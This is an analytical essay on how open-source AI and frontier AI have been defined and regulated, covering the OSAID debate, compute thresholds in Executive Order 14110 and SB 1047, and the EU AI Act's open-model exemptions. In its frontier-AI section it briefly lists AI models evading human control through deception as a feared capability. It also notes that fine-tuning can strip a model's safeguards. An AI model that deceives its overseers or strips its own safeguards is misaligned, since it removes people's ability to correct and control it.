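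OSI's main reply is that developers often cannot legally share the data. Patients may let researchers train a medical model on their records but not publish the records. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works without allowing their redistribution. The rules also differ between countries. Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*, so a dataset containing them may be lawful to share elsewhere but not there. Communities may also control Indigenous knowledge under rules that do not fit copyright licences.

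OSI argues that if the definition required all the data, open-source developers could train only on openly licensed material, while their closed competitors could use everything else. It says open-source AI would then become a small niche and hardly exist in medicine. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes openness in computing, supported the definition for similar reasons, noting that the legal problems with training data are almost always outside developers' control. OSI also disputes that data is source code. The volunteers who analysed existing systems for OSI concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did.

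OSI's argument is strong for hospital records but weaker for a company that could share its data and would rather not. In its FAQ, OSI says developers must share any data they may legally redistribute and may withhold data only for "explainable reasons". The definition itself is less clear, because it explicitly requires only a description of the data and a list of where to find it. It also has no procedure for checking a developer's reasons, so a company worried about copyright lawsuits could declare most of its data unshareable. The company would still have to disclose where the data came from, so Schneier's complaint that the definition allows "secret training data" goes too far. Meta's one-line description of Llama 2's data, for example, would not have met this requirement.

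In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected mainly to the timing. He wrote that OSI had refused to require the data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He thought this favoured companies that wanted to call their current products open source. He also pointed out that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had been a "Thought Leader" for OSI's consultation, and that painters, novelists and musicians, whose work trains these systems, had little part in it.

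Some models would still have qualified as open source if the definition had required developers to publish their training data. OLMo and Amber both passed OSI's test, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that the teams behind the models' chat versions had worked hard to make the training data available. A stricter rule that all the data must carry a free licence would have excluded more models, but complying with such a rule was becoming more practical. By 2025 OSI itself was pointing to open training datasets such as EleutherAI's Common Pile.

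Kühn was unsure whether the stricter rule was right. He considered openly licensed data the ideal but thought an acceptable compromise might exist, though finding it could take the best minds at least a decade. Until then, he wanted OSI to call its text "recommendations". He warned that once companies relied on version 1.0, OSI would find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems were no longer open source. He announced that he would run for OSI's board to get the definition repealed.

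### Who may define the term

OSI cannot stop Meta or anyone else from using the words "open source", because it never secured a trademark on them, as Kühn notes. Its definition has force only if developers accept it, customers ask for it or legislators adopt it. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that at least 20 organisations had endorsed it by December 2024, including the software company Suse, Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation. EleutherAI also supported it. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), Open Future thought the definition was valuable mainly because it states clearly what is not open source, but that people other than developers should help decide what developers must disclose about data.

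The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) argued in *Open Source When We Say So* that OSI was claiming authority through the OSAID's wording. Under the 1998 definition, software could be open source without OSI's approval, and OSI had sometimes declined to approve licences that met the definition's conditions because they duplicated existing ones. The OSAID requires "OSI-approved" terms, so a model whose weights, code and data were released under a new licence that let everybody do anything would not meet the definition until OSI approved the licence. Mitchell thought the drafters might not have noticed this. But if a law adopted the OSAID, a private organisation's approval could decide which developers qualified for an exemption.

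Meta denied that there is a single definition of open-source AI, arguing that earlier definitions do not capture the complexity of current models. Meta had an obvious interest in this position, since its models fail OSI's test, but some people in the open-source movement also doubted that one definition could work. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, compared AI with "cloud" and "mobile" in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition What the Critics Say* (2024). Neither has an open-source definition, she said, because both are categories of products and services made up of many parts. On this view, people should say which parts of an AI system are open. That would be more accurate than one label, but it wouldn't help a legislator who wants to exempt only some developers.

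### Measuring degrees of openness

Other researchers proposed recording how much a developer had released. White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation backs, separates two properties that the word "open" tends to blur. *Openness* concerns the licence, and *completeness* concerns how many of 17 components the developer has published, including the weights, code, datasets, test results and documentation. The framework sorts models into three classes, which the table compares with the OSAID.

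| | Weights | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID | Required | Required | Complete description and list of available sources |
| Class III, "Open Model" | Required | Not required | Summary |
| Class II, "Open Tooling" | Required | Required | Summary |
| Class I, "Open Science" | Required, including checkpoints | Required | The datasets themselves |

A company can reach Class III without publishing its training code, so a model can be an "Open Model" under the framework without being open-source AI under the OSAID. Class I requires the data that OSI's critics wanted, though the datasets may have any licence or none.

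The Model Openness Framework grades completeness but not licensing. If a component required for a class has a restrictive licence, the model does not qualify for that class. White and colleagues therefore call BLOOM, despite its unusually thorough documentation, "source-available", meaning that people can obtain it but only under restrictions. A system either meets the OSAID or fails it, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is wrong to describe the OSAID as treating openness as a spectrum. The paper describes the Model Openness Framework the same way, which is only partly right because it does not grade licensing.

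Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, also grade licences. Their survey began with *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), which compared alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot. By 2024 it covered 40 text generators and six image generators whose developers described them as open. The survey grades text generators on 14 dimensions in three groups: what the developer makes available, how well it documents the system, and how people can access and use it. A system scores 1 point for each dimension on which it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed. Every judgement links to public evidence so others can check it.

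The survey ranked OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat among the most open systems. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else, and some scored barely higher than ChatGPT, which was included as a closed reference point. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. For most systems in the bottom half, developers described the training data only in generic terms, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse attribute to a wish to avoid legal scrutiny.

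Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term *openwashing* for when a company gets a reputation as an open-source developer while withholding the information others would need to examine its work. One common method is to announce a model in a blog post with a table of benchmark scores but no scientific paper. They found that most press reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 repeated Meta's open-source claim without questioning it. They also argue that openwashing takes attention and funding away from smaller groups that release much more. Their survey documented what companies disclosed but did not measure where the funding went.

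The three approaches disagree about BLOOM. OSI would not count it as open source because of its licence, and White and colleagues would not assign it a class. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that, of BloomZ and Llama 2, only BloomZ has a substantial claim to be open source. Their scoring gives equal weight to 14 dimensions, one of which is the licence, so a restrictive licence lowers a well-documented model's score by at most one point. That weighting is reasonable for a researcher who wants to study a model, but good documentation does not make up for a licence that prohibits a company's intended use.

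The two sides debated this on OSI's discussion forum, in a thread titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse presented their survey there and warned that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a single target. Their paper gives the example of a company that releases only its weights under an approved licence and claims the benefits of open source. A participant defending OSI's position replied that open source is binary. The participant argued that software companies had spent 26 years claiming that their restricted products were partly open, and that a scale of openness would help them do the same with AI.

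A legal exemption requires a yes-or-no decision. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse show how to derive one from their scores, either by dividing the scale into bands like those on EU energy labels or by setting a pass mark. Lobbyists could target the pass mark or the weights given to each dimension, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect companies to argue that the easiest dimensions should count most. A graded system therefore still leaves room for lobbying, but it makes it easier to see which disclosures a company wants to avoid.

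### Who profits from the word "open"

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) argues that even a fully open model leaves most of the AI industry's concentration in place. This questions an assumption shared by OSI and its critics, that real openness would spread power over AI more widely. A small company can download the weights, code and data, but it still needs enormous computing power to train a comparable model, and the companies that can afford this are mostly the same few. The paper also finds that companies use "open" and "open source" in confusing ways, often more as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description.

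Large companies can also profit from openness. Outside developers who build on a company's model or programming tools find faults, write improvements and learn its methods, all without pay. The company can use their work in its own products, and its designs may become the industry standard. On this account, Meta gains from Llama's popularity even if it never charges for the model.

In the later version of their paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder and colleagues add that both sides of the policy debate make overly broad claims. Companies that want lighter rules present open AI as good for innovation and democracy, while others present it as a danger to safety. Both sides often rely on ideas from open-source software that do not carry over to AI. If Widder and colleagues are right, exempting open-source models is a poor way to promote competition,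 because it reduces paperwork but not the cost of computing power.

Open weights are still useful to the people who use them. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't depend on the developer's prices or servers, and can fine-tune the model without sending its data to anyone. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a large online forum for people who run models themselves, found that they judge openness less by formal definitions than by what they can do with a model, and above all by access to its weights. It recommends using the term "openwashing" more precisely, since a partly open release can still help others build new products. But these users still depend on large companies for the next model, as Widder and colleagues describe.

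### The dispute in 2026

Researchers increasingly use "open-weight" for models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this term more accurate for most models called open source, and says Llama typically does not count as open source because of its licence and missing training code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) finds no agreed definition of open-source AI but calls the OSAID an influential reference point. Developers of leading models have mostly not adopted the OSAID. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, they continue to write their own licences, and the boundaries between open-source, open-weight and source-available AI remain unsettled.

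OSI has become more welcoming towards open-weight models. In September 2026, when many businesses were campaigning for these models, it agreed that they widen access to AI and help competition. But it still insisted that they give people only some of the four freedoms, and only to a degree. The same month, in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), it backed calls for the United States to develop more open models.

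The OSAID is still at version 1.0. On 21 October 2026, OSI held the first *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) in Raleigh, North Carolina, and invited people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to examine the definition's impact and work out how to apply it. OSI has a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, and plans further meetings on the definition's future.

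## 2023–2024: "Frontier AI" gets a name and a compute threshold

While the open-source movement argued about what a developer has to release, AI companies and policy researchers were settling on a name for the most capable models. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI", defined as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". As in the European Parliament's text of the same summer, a foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks.

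An earlier paper on model evaluation had used "frontier" for models that were roughly as capable as the best existing ones and differed from them in scale, design or abilities. Anderljung and colleagues added danger to the definition. Their examples were models that help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, write persuasive, personalized disinformation, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. They avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using that term for a wider category.

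The definition covered models that *could* have such abilities, since many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone had tested the model. Anderljung and colleagues saw no sufficiently dangerous abilities in the models then on the market, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might have them. The definition left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. For example, it excluded a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to generate more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such programs better.

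The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law, because a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the law applied to it. Some of its 24 listed authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad abilities, whether or not these are dangerous. An appendix considered exempting any model that a regulator expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe, but a new algorithm or dataset might make a seemingly weaker model dangerous. A compute threshold was simpler, and the appendix gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

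In the appendix, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested exempting every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and universities would know they had no duties. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size would have cost close to $100 million or more. They noted, however, that somebody could download an exempt model and train it further until the total passed the threshold. To close this gap, they suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

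### The companies adopt the word

Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announced on 26 July 2023 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body to promote the safe development of frontier models. IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership* quotes the Forum's founding definition, which covered large models that exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition did not mention danger, and taken literally it covered only models better than any that already existed, so a model would have left the category soon after it was finished.

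The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now gives a broader definition for membership. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company therefore only has to beat the best models of a year ago, and the Forum says it chose this wording to include more organisations. These definitions determine who may join a group of leading developers, but they impose no legal duties.

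Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby, but the Forum says that it does not lobby.

Governments soon adopted the word too. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, describes "frontier AI models" as the central term at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

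Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term "frontier AI" as harmful. The term suits the companies building the models, which is one reason to distrust it. "Frontier" is a flattering word for their products, and it draws attention away from the faults of models already on sale and towards models that do not exist yet. The leading developers also know most about these future models, so governments are likely to ask them for advice. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, warned that relying on companies' expertise could bias the rules towards industry, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that received licences.

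The reply is that a narrow category confines regulation to a few firms, the same ones that promoted the term. A start-up or a university is better off under a law on frontier models than under one on all AI. This is a good answer if the law attaches real duties to the category, but it has little force where membership is voluntary and carries only prestige, as in the Forum. The narrow focus also leaves out less advanced models, which can do harm too. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models but says policy should not deal with these alone.

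### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" rather than a frontier model. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Models that met this definition were covered even if they had safeguards. The order's examples of dangerous capabilities were weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. Anderljung and colleagues' paper lists these three and disinformation.

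A developer could hardly tell from this description whether it had to report anything. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write technical criteria, and it set two thresholds to apply until then. These were 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses.

A company developing such a model, or showing that it intended to, had to tell the government about:

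- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they were secured
- the results of its *red-teaming*, another name for adversarial testing, and any steps it took in response

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order did not require companies to run the tests or forbid them from releasing a model that did badly. Heim and Koessler thought the duty to report would still push companies to test, because none would want to look irresponsible to the government.

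Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, even if they had not trained a model. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though in practice it would take longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. The government would have learned from these reports who was able to train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold before anyone tried.

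President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Grok 3, the first released model known to have passed 10^26, came out the following month, so as far as is publicly known, the general threshold never applied to a model on the market. It may still have had some effect, because companies preparing training runs above 10^26 in 2024 had to report their plans.

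### Why 10^26 and 10^25

Hooker (2024) says in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of the policies justified its threshold. The American figure matches an example that Anderljung and colleagues gave three months earlier, though this does not prove that officials took it from them.

The best explanation of the two numbers is their position relative to existing models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26. A threshold at the upper end covers only models larger than any yet built, whose abilities are hardest to predict, but it misses any danger in existing models. A threshold at the lower end also covers the current leaders. Heim and Koessler thought this defensible because some of these models already showed early signs of dangerous abilities and a government might want to check their makers' assurances.

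The United States set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU set its at 10^25. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, was officially above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too. So when EU negotiators lowered their draft threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in December 2023, they extended it from covering no known model to covering GPT-4 and a handful of others.

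The duties also differed. An American developer above the threshold had to report to the government, while a European provider had to meet the AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk, which include reducing that risk. The AI Act was stricter but had the lower threshold, contrary to Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that stricter requirements call for a higher one. However, the Act let a provider argue that its model posed no systemic risk, and the executive order's interim threshold had no such procedure.

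Heim and Koessler also thought the EU's threshold was meant to change over time. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models and gives no date, so they read the category as covering whichever models are at the frontier at the time. On that reading, the Commission would have to raise the threshold as the leading models grew.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made California the first American state to regulate the largest models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of the risk of human extinction from AI, helped draft it. The bill drew on concepts in Biden's order, as Inside Global Tech noted. The bill's title referred to "frontier" models, while its text referred to "covered models".

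The bill the Senate passed on 21 May 2024 still included the performance test as an alternative to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The test would have been awkward to apply because no developer had reported training a model with that much compute, and companies would have had to compare their own models with one that might not exist. By 19 July, when Orrick (2024) summarised the bill, the State Assembly had added the condition that training must cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

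*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that this condition made no difference in the short term, because training with more than 10^26 FLOP already cost over $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, based on a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor, which they called rather optimistic. At that price, a model would have been exempt until it reached about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The exemption would have covered larger models over time, because the computation a dollar buys on such processors had been doubling about every two years. If 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024, the same sum would have bought ten times as much computation about seven years later.

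From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to cover smaller models, but not models that cost less than $100 million to train.

The final text set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for a covered model of its own if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Few would have reached that threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $21 million, so the compute test was harder to meet than the spending test. Even if fine-tuning took 14% of the original training compute, as in the largest ordinary case they knew of, a company would have had to start from a model trained with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned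 Llama 3.1 405B would have been exempt whatever they spent, because that model was not covered.

The table below applies the 2024 thresholds to two existing models and three invented ones, with costs calculated at Heim and Koessler's price. The European column shows whether the Act would presume systemic risk.

| Model | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, estimated above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
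| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Biological model, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| General model, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $84 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| General model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $140 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 would therefore have covered no known models at first, and only a few companies could have afforded to train one that it did cover. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener defended the bill by stressing that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller start-ups.

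Those few companies would have had heavier duties than under the executive order. A late version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required a developer, before it began training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. Developers would have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The shutdown duty and the liability concerned models that a developer directly controlled, which mattered to companies that publish weights because they cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

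The technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). OpenAI also opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, criticised it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI later trained the first released model above 10^26. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 in late August (JURIST, 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*).

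### The governor's veto

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

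The point about specialised models was sound, and Biden's order had already allowed for it with a lower threshold for biology. But many more developers could cross a lower threshold, since Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models. The abilities of these tools also depend more on data quality, which makes compute a worse guide to danger. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their definition because they expected other laws to cover them.

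The argument is weaker as a reason for a veto. If small models can also be dangerous, California could have added rules for them. The veto spared developers of large models the bill's duties and did nothing about small models. Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, and extending the bill to smaller models would have burdened many more innovators.

Newsom's complaint about use revived the EU's recent dispute over whether to regulate a model or what people do with it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that if developers are allowed to build a dangerous system, rules about its permitted uses come too late, because nobody can enforce them on the users or on the system itself. As in the European debate, this argument is more convincing for weapons than for hiring software.

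Newsom announced that academics including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would head a study of the leading models' risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

### Should compute decide who is examined?

The case for using compute rests on its practical advantages. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four: governments can detect it, deny people access to it and count it, and only a few companies make the specialised chips. Heim and Koessler applied this reasoning to thresholds, and Pistillo and co-authors also defended compute as a first filter.

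Heim and Koessler's argument depends on a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the size of its errors when predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if they pursue the wrong goals. These correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But a developer cannot easily reduce training compute without making the model worse. Test results come later, cost more and are easier to manipulate.

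They therefore wanted regulation in two stages. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer had to take. The US Environmental Protection Agency already works this way, first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carrying out a full risk assessment only if it does. Some precautions could apply from the start, as long as the developer could drop them once the model proved safe.

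Hooker, who then headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thought thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. She had been a listed author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, although according to a note in the paper, listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. She argued that better data and training methods were making small models much more capable, so a fixed amount of compute was becoming a less reliable measure of what a model could do. Falcon 180B, for instance, performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

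That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a small model trained on enough text can use more compute than a larger one. But Hooker's broader point does not depend on it. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they expected the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

The two sides differed more sharply over improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. They still preferred to count only the main run, because fine-tuning uses little compute and developers repeat it constantly. A regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. Hooker objected that the count also left out the computation a model does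 while answering questions, which can change its risks considerably. Heim and Koessler doubted that such techniques would let a model skip several generations of growth, but they wrote before reasoning models became common.

Hooker also found the unit itself poorly defined. The policies left loopholes because they did not say in enough detail which operations a developer had to count. She cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to manipulate it. Better counting rules can fix much of this, and the European Commission has since issued some.

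Hooker also objected that thresholds lead governments to assign scarce staff to hypothetical dangers. Models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP already produce toxic text and leak private information memorised in training. Heim and Koessler answered that other rules should deal with these harms, and that most AI regulation should not depend on compute. The EU's AI Act includes such rules, which cover smaller models and specific uses. Hooker's objection was stronger in the United States, where Congress had passed no general AI law.

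Much of the disagreement is about what a developer above the threshold must do. If it only has to report and run tests, mistakenly including a harmless model places little burden on the developer, and a crude measure is good enough. Biden's order came close to this. SB 1047 went further by requiring a shutdown mechanism before training, when nobody could yet have tested the model. Hooker's criticism applies with more force to a law like that, but it also applies to any threshold, however light the duties, when a dangerous model falls below it and no one examines the model.

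Hooker proposed replacing fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts to cover a set percentage of the models released each year, along with an index combining several measures of performance and risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, recommended that governments use dynamic thresholds. Cohere sells language models, so it had an interest in the outcome.

A moving threshold would stop the number of regulated models from growing every year. Under fixed thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. But a developer could no longer be sure before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors released that year. A percentage also tracks danger no better than a fixed number does. If every leading model became able to help build a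 weapon, the law would still cover only the top few.

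## 2025–2026: What openness excuses a developer from

The EU's AI Act treats open releases more leniently in three places. Article 2(12) exempts AI *systems*, meaning finished products, from the Act if they are released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't apply if the system is high-risk, involves a banned practice or falls under Article 50, which among other things requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open general-purpose *models* from only some of their duties.

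A developer that publishes a model's weights and also runs a chatbot on it may be exempt from documenting the model but still have to tell the chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. Huxiu's commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) warns Chinese AI companies about this because some had assumed that open weights would exempt them from both requirements.

Both model exemptions depend on a "free and open-source licence". Legislators left the term undefined, and the European Commission defined it in its July 2025 guidelines.

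### What the licence must allow

A provider qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

*Access* means anyone can obtain the model without payment. The provider may verify who is downloading it for security reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. *Use* means the provider will not enforce its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model. *Modification* must also be free. *Redistribution* may come with conditions, such as crediting the author or passing the model on under the same terms.

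The guidelines give examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- use for research or non-commercial purposes only
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

The third example matches the cap in Meta's Llama licences, although the guidelines do not name Meta.

So far this is close to the Open Source Initiative's position. But the Commission also accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that bar uses of a model that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and not single out categories of users. This exception is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the same guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms. A provider that relies on the exception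 takes a legal risk until the Court of Justice or the Commission settles the point.

BLOOM, which OSI rejects because its licence bans harmful uses, might qualify under the guidelines if each ban is proportionate to a serious risk.

### Payment and publication

A free licence is not enough if the provider makes money from access in another way. The Commission counts it as monetisation if a provider gives academics free use of the model but charges businesses, requires users to buy support to get the model, or offers the model only on its own website and makes users pay or view advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it.

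A company that gives away the weights can still sell optional technical support, extra tools or a premium version, provided the free model remains fully usable. This suits developers such as DeepSeek, which publishes weights and also charges for access through its own servers. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company in EU law, do not count as monetisation.

The provider must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its abilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product.

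### What an exempt developer is spared and still owes

A qualifying provider does not have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering matters such as the training process, test results, computing resources and energy consumption
- prepare separate documentation for companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

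The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from Recital 102: open models contribute to research and growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and usage information ensures a high level of transparency. The second reason is weak, because weights reveal little about how a developer trained or tested a model. The Commission itself notes that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

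For that reason, every provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The policy must respect opt-outs, since EU law lets rights holders exclude their works from automated text and data mining. The scope of the exception that allows such mining is still uncertain. In July, the European Commission (2026) noted that a case on the exception, C-250/25, was pending before the Court of Justice.

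According to the recital quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that companies can protect trade secrets. A copyright holder may learn from it which large collections a developer used, but it does not give enough detail to rebuild the model.

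### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

Under the exemption, publishing a model replaces some of the paperwork. Publication does not stop a capable model from helping with a cyberattack, and may make misuse easier, so the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Whatever the licence, providers of these models must produce the documentation from which smaller open models are exempt and meet the Act's extra safety duties.

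A developer can therefore lose the exemption without touching its licence, simply by training a successor that crosses 10^25 FLOP.

The rules for companies that modify such a model give regulators more cause for concern. Anyone who retrains a systemic-risk model heavily enough to meet the guidelines' one-third rule becomes the provider of another systemic-risk model. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes far less retraining, so whoever does it has none of a provider's duties, and the original developer can no longer intervene.

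### The European test beside the OSAID

The AI Act and the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) ask for different things, and neither is simply the stricter of the two.

| | EU exemption, as the Commission reads it | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public, under OSI-approved terms |
| Training code | Not required | Required |
| Training data | General summary, owed by all providers | Complete description and list of available sources |
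| Safety restrictions on use | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed |
| Cap on a user's size | Disqualifies | Disqualifies |
| Charging for access | Disqualifies | Not considered |
| Very capable model | Exemption ends at systemic risk | No effect |

The European test depends mainly on what people may do with a model and whether they have to pay for it. The OSAID also requires that they be able to study the model and build something equivalent.

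### Six releases under both tests

The next table applies the two tests to six models. The results are interpretations of the rules, not official decisions, because the Commission judges case by case and OSI does not certify models. Except for gpt-oss, the compute figures are pre-training estimates from the 6 × N × D formula.

| Model | Licence | Training compute (FLOP) | EU exemption | OSAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
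| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MIT | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Modified MIT | 3.0 × 10^24 | Probably | No |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Below 7.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | Apache 2.0 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick's training compute is well under 10^25 FLOP, but the model fails the EU's open-source test solely because its licence includes a user cap and excludes people and companies based in the EU. Meta will therefore have to provide the full documentation.

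Mistral has one model that appears to qualify for the open-source exemption and another that does not. It released Mistral Small 3.2 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use the model for anything. Mistral has not published the size of the training set, but training probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. A model with 24 billion parameters would have needed about 69 trillion tokens to reach that level, more than four times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The licence for the older and larger Mistral Large 2 limits it to research and non-commercial use, which is the first restriction on the Commission's list.

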